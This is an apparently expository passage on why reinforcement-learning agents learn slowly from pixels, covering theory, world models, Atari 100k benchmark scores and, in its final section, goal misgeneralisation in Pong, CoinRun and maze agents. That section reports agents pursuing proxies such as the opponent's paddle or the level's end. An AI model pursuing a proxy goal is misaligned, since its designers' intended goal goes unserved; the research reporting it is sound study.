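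The counterexample is a collection of $N$ numbered trees. Each tree branches in two at every step and ends in $N$ numbered leaves, so with $N$ = 1,024, the agent makes ten left-or-right choices to reach a leaf. The agent starts at the root of a random tree and earns a reward of 1 only if it ends at the leaf with the same number as the tree. An agent that sees the tree's true number needs no practice, because it already knows the rules.

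Now suppose the screen shows the wrong tree number, always shifted by the same unknown amount. There are only 1,024 possible shifts, so $\log|\Phi|$ is about 7. But each failed attempt rules out only one shift, and looking at the branches doesn't help because all the trees look alike. Amortila and colleagues prove that the agent needs at least on the order of $N/\log N$ episodes, which is about 150 here, ignoring constants. With twenty choices instead of ten, $N$ is about a million and the figure rises to about 76,000, while $\log|\Phi|$ only doubles to 14. The agent knew the rules from the start, so it needs all these episodes just to learn to read the screen.

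The same construction rules out similar guarantees for many settings where theorists assume that the values of states follow some regular pattern. The agent can't use the pattern until it knows which images belong to which states, and the pattern is too weak for the agent to learn this from it. Environments with known rules and no randomness, even in the starting state, are an exception, because the agent can plan the whole episode without looking at the screen.

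Amortila and colleagues also found a condition that restores tractability, which they call pushforward coverability. It requires the following coefficient to be small:

$$C_{\text{push}} = \max_h \inf_{\mu} \sup_{s,a,s'} \frac{P_{h-1}(s' \mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}$$

For each step, we look for a single distribution $\mu$ over next states such that no action, taken in any state, makes any next state much more likely than $\mu$ does. The coefficient is small if such a $\mu$ exists. It is 1 if the next state always comes from the same distribution, whatever the agent does, because we can use that distribution as $\mu$. At worst, it equals the number of states.

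When the coefficient is small, the number of episodes an agent needs is polynomial in $C_{\text{push}}$, the number of actions, the horizon, $1/\varepsilon$, $\log|\Phi|$ and the logarithm of the number of possible rule sets. It depends directly on the number of states only through $\log\log|\mathcal{S}|$, which is about 3.3 for $10^{12}$ states. This guarantee covers only the amount of data, so the computation might still be impractical.

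The condition helps most when different situations tend to lead to the same next states. It helps little in a deterministic game, such as one where the ball bounces by fixed rules. If every action leads to one next state with certainty, $\mu$ has to give each of those states a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{push}}$, so the coefficient is the number of states that can come next. The theory therefore doesn't settle how hard a game like Pong is, because the counterexample is contrived and the guarantee is weak for deterministic games.

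A second way out is to show the agent the true states after each episode, though it still has to act from images. Learning the decoder then becomes an ordinary classification problem with a correct label for every image. Suppose the agent updates its decoder $T$ times and plays $K$ episodes between updates. Compared with an agent that always sees the state, its expected loss of return is larger by at most about

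$$\frac{2K}{T}\,H\log|\Phi|$$

up to logarithmic factors. This extra loss shrinks towards zero as the number of updates grows, and the result holds for any algorithm that works well on the latent states. It requires a source of true states, which a simulator can provide and the real world usually can't.

### Replacing the image with the true state

With simulated robots, researchers can directly measure how much harder it is to learn from images, because the simulator provides the position and velocity of every joint. Yarats and colleagues trained SAC on six tasks, both from images and from this true state. The maximum score on each task is close to 1,000.

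| Task | Numbers in the true state | Training episodes | Score from images | Score from true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | 12 | 1,000 | 645 | 945 |
| Make a two-legged figure walk | 24 | 1,000 | 33 | 974 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 8 | 2,000 | 593 | 981 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 5 | 2,000 | 758 | 860 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 7 | 2,500 | 121 | 953 |
| Make a cheetah-like figure run | 17 | 3,000 | 366 | 836 |

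The size of the true state alone does not explain the gap. The arm's state has only seven numbers, but the image-based agent did far worse with the arm than with the pole or the finger. The tasks also differ in how often they give rewards, which are rare for the arm and the cup.

Learning from the true state helped much more here than learning from the Atari console's memory had helped Bellemare and colleagues' linear learner, probably because positions and velocities are easier to learn from than raw memory contents.

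Another experiment by Yarats and colleagues suggests that the image-based agent's main problem was learning to see. They trained an agent to walk, using the reward and also requiring its network to reconstruct the image. They then reused its image filters for standing and running, where the figure looked the same but the rewards were different. SAC learned these tasks much better with the reused filters than from scratch. Since the filters helped with rewards they weren't trained on, the original difficulty can't have been only in learning what to do.

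In the same paper, however, a new agent trained on images did better than one trained on the true states when neither could collect its own experience. Both learned only from all the experience that an earlier image-based agent had collected during training. The researchers suggest that this experience, which came from a policy learned from images, may have differed too much from what a state-based agent would have collected for itself.

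If they are right, part of the usual advantage of training on the true state comes from better data. An agent that knows where its limbs are soon behaves more sensibly, so it sees more useful situations, which is the opposite of the vicious circle in Pong. The comparison isn't entirely clean, though, because the image-based agent was also trained to reconstruct images.

Yarats and colleagues also tried to train the filters directly by having the network predict the true state from the image while it learned the task. This helped less than they expected and made the agent worse at catching the ball in the cup. Their explanation is that a few numbers per image provide too little feedback to train so many filters. The result doesn't contradict the theorem on revealed states, which assumes that the classifier succeeds and that the decoder has no other job. In the experiment, the same filters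 had to support both the prediction and a changing policy.

Images may also lack some of the information in the true state. Srinivas and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the true state from stacks of three frames and compared its errors with the performance of their agent, CURL, which is also trained to match differently cropped copies of the same images. The errors were low on tasks that CURL learned as efficiently as an agent given the true state. They were higher for the running cheetah and the walking figure, and highest for a humanoid and a swimmer, on which image-based agents made no progress.

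The researchers conclude that in the harder tasks, the frames may not contain enough information about the state. This is plausible because one limb can hide another and three frames give only a rough idea of speed. But a network can also predict badly because it is too small or poorly trained. Song and colleagues ran a similar test on three tasks and found persistent errors that were largest early in an episode. They gave the same warning about their own result.

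### The connection between seeing and deciding

Part of the trouble may also be how the filters connect to the rest of the network. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) investigated why larger networks often perform worse in this field, when they usually perform better in supervised learning. In the networks they studied, the convolutional layers output a grid with several channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position. The next layer, which starts to combine this information into a decision, has a separate weight for every position and channel.

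This connection can be very large. A grid of 11 by 11 positions with 32 channels, connected to 512 units, has 11 × 11 × 32 × 512 = 1,982,464 weights. The network has to learn separately what a pattern means at each of the 121 positions, again using only the reward.

Sokar and Castro trained Rainbow on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps each. When they widened all the layers fourfold, performance fell. It fell by nearly the same amount when they widened only the connection, until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one. Many units just after the connection had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input, but few units in the convolutional layers had. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's output highlighted irrelevant background.

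The researchers then replaced the grid with one average per channel, a standard technique called global average pooling. In the example above, this reduces the connection to 32 × 512 = 16,384 weights. The larger networks then performed much better, and the maps highlighted the relevant parts of the screen. Performance also improved on the full set of 60 games and in the short test of 100,000 decisions. Adding more convolutional layers before the connection also helped a lot, which suggests that the later layers had trouble using low-level features.

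The study shows that an agent can have working filters and still fail to make good use of them, so some of the inefficiency of pixel-based agents comes from a design choice that is easy to change. It doesn't measure how many extra samples agents need in total to learn from pixels, because none of its agents received the true state.

### Training an expert on the true state and copying it

If learning to see and learning to act interfere with each other, engineers with a simulator can separate them through privileged expert distillation. They first use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an expert that receives the true state. Then they train an image-based student policy to choose the same actions as the expert. Engineers have used this method for self-driving cars and walking robots.

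The student doesn't have to wait for rewards, because the expert provides a correct action for every image. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the student learns from recordings of the expert. It may then perform poorly when its own mistakes lead to situations that the expert never encountered. An algorithm called DAgger avoids this problem by letting the student act and asking the expert what it would have done in each situation the student reaches.

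To find out when distillation works, Song and colleagues analysed a Block MDP with faulty images. With probability $1-\delta$ the agent sees a normal image from the current state's block, and with probability $\delta$ it may see anything. When the latent dynamics are deterministic, a student that remembers the last $L$ steps and has unlimited training data falls short of the best policy by at most

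$$O(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

on a scale where the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. If one image in a hundred is faulty, each extra frame in memory multiplies the second term by about 0.28. Older images remain useful because the state changes in a predictable way, so the student can correct for a bad image with the help of earlier ones.

This can fail when the dynamics are random. In the extreme case, the state is reshuffled at every step, so earlier images contain no information about the current state. A student that misreads one image in a hundred then makes about one wrong choice in an episode of 100 steps, however much it remembers. Song and colleagues prove that in such an environment no image-based policy can closely reproduce the expert's episodes once $\delta H$ is around 1. Reinforcement learning from images avoids this difficulty because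 it searches for the policy that works best with imperfect images instead of copying one that needs perfect information.

Distillation also can't teach a student to gather information that the expert never needs. If a sign shows which of two doors hides a prize, an expert that already knows the answer will walk straight to the right door. The student needs to read the sign first, but the expert gives it no example of doing so.

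Song and colleagues tested the role of randomness on a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. Without added noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three and trained faster than reinforcement learning from images, even counting the time spent training the expert. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but clearly worse on the dog and the humanoid. These comparisons are in computing time, so they don't directly measure how many samples distillation saves.

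The researchers then added random noise to the motor commands of the dog and the humanoid. The more noise they added, the better reinforcement learning from images did relative to DAgger. Letting the agents remember more frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but it didn't help the students.

They also found that a student can do better by copying an expert trained with more noise than the student's own environment has. In an environment with a noise level of 0.2, the improvement was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. An expert trained with heavy noise seems to act more consistently across similar states, so a student that is unsure of the exact state can still guess the right action. The advantage disappeared with deterministic dynamics, where the student can usually work out the state anyway.

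## Faster learning from pixels without human concepts

In two hours of Pong, an agent receives less than two kilobytes of information through the reward but about 700 megabytes of small grey frames. Most of the frame data is repetition, but the imbalance still suggests training the image filters on the frames as well as on the reward. In self-supervised learning, the agent can predict a hidden part of what it saw, or the next frame, and then check the prediction against its own recording. This adds terms to the agent's loss and requires no human labels, list of objects or vocabulary.

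### Training the filters on the images

The simplest method changes the images but not the loss. DrQ, an agent from 2020, randomly shifts its stored frames by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically before training on them. This gives 81 possible versions of each image, all with the same value, so the network gains little by memorising exact positions. Image augmentation like this works only if the change doesn't affect the value. Shifting a Pong screen is harmless because the ball and both paddles move together, but mirroring it would put the agent's paddle on its opponent's side.

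Reconstruction adds a real second task. One network $f$ compresses the image $o$ into a short list of features, and another network $g$ has to redraw the image from them:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert o - g(f(o)) \rVert^2$$

This is the loss that helped Yarats and colleagues' walking figure. Its weakness is that it weights every pixel equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DyMoDreamer* that the ball in Pong can be a single pixel, which is 0.02% of a 64-by-64 image. A network that draws everything perfectly except the ball has a tiny error, but an agent that relied on it would lose every point.

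In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem without images. They studied an agent that learns features by predicting its next readings, such as joint angles and speeds. It did well on several simulated robots but scored 66 on a running dog, where a rival method scored 300. A few readings with very large ranges accounted for most of the prediction error, so training largely ignored the others. Their remedy is to divide each reading by its typical spread. That doesn't help with the ball, because its pixel already has the same range as every other pixel.

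Contrastive learning avoids redrawing anything. CURL, the agent of Srinivas and colleagues, crops the same frames in two different ways and learns to recognise that the two crops belong together. If $q$ stands for the features of one crop, $k_+$ for those of its partner, $k_i$ for those of crops from other frames, and $W$ for a learned matrix, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

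Suppose there are four candidates, and the true partner scores 2 while the other three score 0. The fraction is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or about 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the network couldn't tell the candidates apart, the fraction would be 1/4 and the loss 1.39. But any visible difference between frames helps lower this loss. In Pong, the network could match many pairs by the score display without locating the ball.

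A fourth approach is to predict the features of future frames instead of their pixels. An agent called SPR, short for self-predictive representations, takes its features at time $t$ and the next few actions, predicts the features $\hat z_{t+k}$ of later frames, and compares them with the features $z_{t+k}$ that it computes when those frames arrive:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(\hat z_{t+k}, z_{t+k})$$

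The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction. The network no longer has to predict unpredictable details, but it can now make its predictions always right by giving every frame the same features, which are useless. Researchers prevent this collapse in several ways. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) keep the loss from adjusting the target features and train the image filters at 0.3 times the rate of the predictor.

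Whether it is better to predict pixels or features depends on the task. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which predicting features worked better when observations were noisy or distracting, and predicting observations worked better when rewards were rare. JEDI, which predicts features, allows a fairly controlled comparison on Atari because Lim and colleagues built it from DIAMOND, which predicts pixels. Both agents make predictions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. JEDI's average score was almost the same as DIAMOND's, 145.0% of human level against 145.9%, with 38 hours of training per game instead of 98. It did better at games where DIAMOND was very weak and worse at some where DIAMOND was strong.

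### Practising in a learned simulator

An agent that can predict what follows from its actions can also practise on its own predictions. It plays for a while, fits a world model to the recording, improves its policy inside the model, and goes back to the real game with the better policy. DreamerV3 (2023) is the best-known agent of this type. DyMoDreamer builds on it and, apart from a term for changes between frames, uses the loss

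$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{reward}} + L_{\text{continue}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$$

The first three terms train the model to reconstruct the frame, predict the reward and predict whether the game continues. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ trains it to predict the next frame's features, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ trains it to make those features easier to predict. The policy then learns entirely from sequences of features that the model generates, so the agent can practise for many more steps than it plays in the real game.

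*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which also uses its model while it plays. Before each move it imagines many continuations, and it trains its policy on the moves that came out best. Its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), uses the same kind of search to reassess old experience. An agent that learns from two hours of play improves so quickly that its early recordings reflect a much worse policy. Searching from those old positions with the present policy and model gives a more current estimate of their value.

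*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how objects in imagined games vanish, double or turn into other objects as the sequence gets longer. Many models cut the screen into patches and generate every patch of the next frame afresh, so nothing ensures that a monster in one frame remains the same monster in the next. Kim and colleagues' method fills each position with either a patch copied from the previous frame or a new one, and chooses the combination that best fits the model's predictions without moving any patch too far. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, this raised the return from 67.4% of the maximum to 72.5%, compared with 65.0% for a human expert. On the game's other measure, which gives more weight to rare achievements, the agent scored 35.6% and the expert 50.5%.

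To try to reduce the experience it needs, an agent can also reuse filters from a network trained on photographs or videos, a standard practice in image recognition. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) found that world-model agents learned no faster with pretrained features than with features learned from scratch. When Lim and colleagues replaced JEDI's features with those of a separately trained image-compression network, its performance on five Atari games fell more than with any other change they made to how it learns its features. Features that are good for reconstructing or classifying images may leave out what a particular game requires.

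### The Atari 100k test

Researchers compare these methods on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games. The agent may make 100,000 decisions in each game. Each decision lasts four frames, so the total is 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours at 60 frames a second. That is close to the two hours DeepMind's tester spent practising each game. The selection of games somewhat favours the agents. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the 26 games require no advanced exploration or memory, and Montezuma's Revenge is not among them.

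The scores below are human-normalised and averaged over the 26 games. They come from *EfficientZero V2*, Zhang and colleagues, and *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The DQN figures come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*.

| Agent | Year | Main addition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Practice in predicted video | 44.3% | 14.4% |
| CURL | 2020 | Contrastive loss | 38.1% | 17.5% |
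| DrQ | 2020 | Shifted images | 35.7% | 26.8% |
| SPR | 2020 | Prediction of future features | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Learned model with search | 194.5% | 109.0% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Practice in a world model | 125% | 49% |
| BBF | 2023 | Larger network, more updates, prediction of future features | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Better search and value estimates | 242.8% | 128.6% |
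| DIAMOND | 2024 | World model that predicts detailed frames | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | World model with extra features for movement | 156.6% | 71.3% |
| EASimulus | 2026 | World model that also predicts which pixels change | 181.8% | 77.3% |
| DQN with 500 times as much play | 2015 | None | 220% | 95.9% |

BBF needs only 400,000 frames to roughly match the results DQN got from 200 million, and EfficientZero V2 exceeds those results. The 2016 criticism that learning from pixels is slow therefore no longer holds in its original form. BBF also does much better at Frostbite, though it still trails the human tester. After two hours of play, it has 55% of the tester's score, compared with less than 3.5% for the improved version of DQN that Lake and colleagues discussed.

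Many agents in the table have a mean above human level and a median below it. Peng and colleagues' scores for EASimulus show how this happens. In Boxing, the human scores 12.1 points and random play 0.1, so each extra point adds more than eight percentage points. EASimulus scores 87.4, or 728%. It reaches 815% in Breakout and 699% in Krull. These three games contribute almost half of the sum of its 26 percentages, and its mean over the other 23 games is 108%. In Private Eye, where the human scores 69,571, the agent scores 100, or 0.1%. Compared with a human-level score, the Breakout result raises the mean by more than 27 percentage points, while the Private Eye result lowers it by less than 4. The median doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent is at its best games. EASimulus beats the human in 12 of the 26 games, so its median is below human level, halfway between its 85% in Kung Fu Master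 and its 69% in Bank Heist.

Some researchers prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of all runs and averages the rest. EASimulus scores 100.4% on this measure. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, reports 104.5% for BBF and 102.0% for EfficientZero. These three scores are much closer together than the three systems' means.

Papers on this test often announce a new record, sometimes only among certain kinds of agent. DyMoDreamer's claim covers only world-model agents without search, because Zhang and colleagues leave out both EfficientZero and BBF. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) makes the same restriction but names EfficientZero V2 as the overall leader. None of the 2026 mean or median scores here exceeds EfficientZero V2's.

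The number of runs varies too. *Bigger, Better, Faster* averages 50 runs per game for BBF but only three for EfficientZero, and its mean for SPR over 100 runs is 61.6%, not the 70.4% in the table above. Lim and colleagues tried two batch sizes for JEDI and kept the better result for each game, which slightly raises its scores. EfficientZero V2's reported mean and median don't quite match its listed scores for individual games, which give a mean of 268% and a median of 123%. It leads either way, but differences of a few points between agents mean little.

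### Where BBF's gains come from

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks BBF's ingredients by importance. The larger network comes first, followed by more training on each observation and periodic partial resets of the weights, which keep the network able to learn. Predicting future features comes sixth. At its best setting, BBF makes eight updates per decision, while DQN makes one every four decisions. Much of BBF's sample efficiency therefore comes from making 32 times as many updates on the same experience, with precautions against the damage the extra updates would otherwise do.

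Making the network larger doesn't help by itself. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network five times wider, its interquartile mean fell from 84% to 72%. Averaging the value estimates of five networks of the original size gave 96%, but took about eight times as much computation as using one. All three agents made only two updates per decision to save computing time, so these numbers are not comparable with BBF's best result.

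### The case against building in human concepts

BBF could illustrate Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton reviews the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision and finds the same pattern in each. Researchers built in what they understood about the problem, which was satisfying and helped for a while. Progress then stalled, and eventually a method that relied on search or learning, with much more computation, overtook them. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, which favours methods that can use more of it. Human knowledge doesn't grow as fast as available computation, and building it in tends to make a method too complicated to benefit from more computation. He concludes that we should build in the ability to discover things rather than what we have already discovered.

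"Reward is enough", which Sutton published with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in 2021, goes further and proposes that abilities such as perception, memory and social intelligence arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and take account of other squirrels. On this view, nobody needs to give an agent the concept of a nut, since it will form one if doing so increases its reward. Silver and his co-authors say they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

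The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that the successes of deep learning are full of human design, including convolution itself. This is true, but Sutton had already said that modern vision systems build in convolution and certain invariances. Their disagreement is over how much built-in knowledge is too much, and the Atari agents provide some evidence. Augmentation relies on a small shift changing nothing important. Zhang and colleagues assume that moving things deserve extra attention, and cite research on infants in support. Kim and colleagues assume that things persist and don't jump across the screen. These are all human ideas about the world, and they all raised scores. These ideas hold in nearly every game, while "keys open doors" holds in a few. The evidence favours building in very general knowledge over building in specific knowledge or none.

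Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection in 2019. He argued that a learner needs few built-in assumptions when data are plentiful, but needs human knowledge when data are scarce. This seems the better argument for a robot, which cannot play for 924 hours. BBF weakens it by showing that computation can replace some of the missing data. However, Feigenbaum and colleagues' result suggests that replacing data this way takes more and more computation, since a gain of 12 percentage points required eight times as much.

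The agents that learn fastest on Atari do not rely on reward alone, but defenders of "Reward is enough" can answer that the other losses only speed up what reward would eventually teach. Whose reward the agent maximises is a harder question. "Scalar reward is not enough", a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, argues that a single number cannot properly represent several conflicting goals, and that an agent built to maximise such a number may be unsafe. Even without conflicting goals, Silver's argument makes an agent's concepts depend on what its reward measures, as when the squirrel learns about nuts because it gets hungry. The argument gives no reason to expect an agent to learn a concept that matters to people but does not affect its reward.

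### Strong players with weak simulators

The added losses don't ensure that an agent learns what matters to people, because none of them measures it. Reconstruction favours whatever covers many pixels, and contrastive learning favours whatever distinguishes one frame from another. Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on movement would have neglected the carrots in Gopher, which the player has to protect, because they stand still. They kept the ordinary features alongside the new ones for this reason, but recognising the problem required people who knew the game.

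*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) tested how well world models capture something that obviously matters. The researchers trained five world-model agents on Pong, froze each agent's world model, and let an independent Pong player act inside it. The ball disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle vanished, and one model failed to respond properly to the player's actions. The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

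| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and the original DreamerV3 policy was already weak, while Peng and colleagues' version scored 17.1. The other four drops are still too large to dismiss, and the pattern extends beyond Pong. Across all 26 games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 or 23 games for three of the agents and in every game for STORM. The researchers left DIAMOND out of this comparison because it needed too much computation.

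The researchers suggest that an agent can learn to play well in a poor simulator because new experience keeps correcting the simulator, so it only has to be roughly right about situations close to those the agent has just met. To check this, they froze the simulators partway through training and kept training the policies. The results were mixed, so the explanation is incomplete at best. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND declined, TWISTER declined less, Simulus did not decline, and STORM showed no consistent trend.

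The study shows that a high score is poor evidence that an agent's world model represents the game correctly, even the parts that the reward depends on. It doesn't show that the agents themselves ignore the ball, since an agent that scores near 20 must respond to it somehow.

To strengthen the models' grasp of the ball, the researchers marked its pixels in every training image and added a separate loss for them:

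$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (\hat x_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of marked pixels, $|B|$ is their number, $x_i$ is the true value of pixel $i$, and $\hat x_i$ is the predicted value. When the ball is off the screen, the loss is zero. Because the loss averages over only the marked pixels, a one-pixel ball counts as much as a large one. The researchers trained new models on one fixed recording of play, with and without this loss, then trained the same kind of policy inside each model. The loss improved results for DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER and Simulus by 5.8 to 12.0 points. STORM stayed at −21, and the best average was still only −1.0.

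The improvement depended on people who knew that the ball mattered and could point to it. The researchers acknowledge that this approach doesn't extend naturally to rules or mechanisms that have no particular place on the screen. They cite "The Bitter Lesson" and hope for methods that discover the important concepts by themselves. In Pong, such a method could learn from the score that the ball matters, but it would have no comparable clue about things people care about that never affect the score.

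## Why agents learn features that people do not mean

An agent can win at Pong without following the ball directly. If something else on the screen moves with the ball, the agent can follow that instead and win just as often.

### When two features predict the same reward

Suppose part of a network has to estimate the ball's height $y$ from two features. One responds to the ball and the other to the opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball. In training, both features are proportional to $y$, but the paddle is larger, so the network's filters respond to it $k$ times as strongly. The estimate is

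$$\hat y = w_{\text{ball}}\,y + w_{\text{paddle}}\,k\,y$$

The error is zero whenever $w_{\text{ball}} + k\,w_{\text{paddle}} = 1$. With $k = 3$, the network could use only the ball (weights 1 and 0), only the paddle (weights 0 and 1/3), or a mixture. All have the same loss, so the reward contains no information about which feature people care about.

If both weights start at zero, each gradient descent step changes the paddle's weight three times as much as the ball's. The paddle feature is also three times as large, so when the error reaches zero, the paddle supplies $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the estimate, or 90% for $k = 3$. Training then stops changing the weights, so the network never learns to use the ball more. If we hide the paddle, the estimate drops to a tenth of the correct value.

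Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows how an easy feature can crowd out an equally good one that is harder to extract. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it may just memorise moves. There must also be a possible shortcut, which they call a proxy. They expect agents to learn a proxy if it is easier to detect than the goal or if they encounter it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

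### Steering by the opponent's paddle

The Pong example comes from an experiment in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), who built an agent that chooses its moves with a readable decision tree. When they followed its decisions in Pong, they found it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

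This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship, was 99.6%. Kendall's coefficient, which measures how consistently two quantities put pairs of moments in the same order, was 96.4%. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 98% of pairs, the paddle was higher at the moment when the ball was higher. The correlation is probably somewhat lower when a skilled agent plays, because a skilled agent wins points by getting the ball past the opponent.

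The researchers suggest that the paddle is also the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation fits agents that learn from pixels better than it fits the agent with the decision tree, which read object positions from the console's memory.

To test whether other agents used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball was still visible and behaved as before. Yet ordinary convolutional agents, which had averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, dropped to the level of random play, about −20.7, as did the agent with the decision tree. The researchers repaired their own agent by removing the opponent from its input and retraining it, which showed that an agent can learn to play without seeing the opponent.

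The drop strongly suggests that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle, although a screen with only one paddle is also unlike anything in their training, and this alone might have caused the drop. A variation called LazyEnemy keeps everything visible. The opponent plays normally until it has returned the ball, then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make the game easier.

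Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents trained for 200 million frames. DQN fell from 19 points to −15, and PPO from 18 to −15. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, a drop that could be due to chance, so not every agent depends heavily on the shortcut. DQN and PPO still scored above random play, which scores −20.6, and this suggests they made some use of the ball.

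### What the importance maps missed

Before these tests, researchers could have looked at an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for their Pong agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect from an agent that understands the game.

The maps may still have been accurate. An agent could use the ball's horizontal position to time its move and the opponent's paddle to decide how high to go. Both objects would then influence its output, so the map would highlight both. Such a map shows which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them or what it would do if two cues conflicted. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on how faithful and detailed such explanations are.

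This also affects how we should read the maps in Sokar and Castro's study, where better-connected networks highlighted the relevant parts of the screen. The maps are evidence that these networks had stopped relying on irrelevant background, but they don't show that the networks used the relevant objects as a person would.

### Running past the coin

Researchers designed the platform game CoinRun to test how well agents generalise. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of different levels is practically unlimited.

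Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents from pixels on this game, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, and going right doesn't require recognising a coin.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, or it was a "device" that followed some arbitrary rule $d$:

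$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

In a small grid world, the researchers could calculate both quantities. A player that walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a player that had memorised its route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as games get larger, so the researchers had to judge CoinRun players by their behaviour.

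An agent can collect many of the moved coins without having learned to seek them, because it often runs into them by accident on its way to the right. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin.

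They also checked what the agent had learned to value. PPO, like SAC, trains an actor alongside a critic that estimates returns. The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Yet maps of what influenced the critic highlighted both the coin and the end wall, with the wall at least as prominent. As in Pong, an object could appear on the map without having the influence the map suggested.

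To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor and the critic had trained on the same reward but learned different shortcuts.

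A maze experiment shows that sometimes there is no correct feature for the agent to find. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, after excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and even a person couldn't tell which from the training mazes alone. A reward function learned from human choices can be ambiguous in the same way.

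In another maze, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agents collected keys they couldn't use before opening the last chests. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the agent's inventory. Keys had never earned a reward, but they were more frequent than opened chests and usually led to one.

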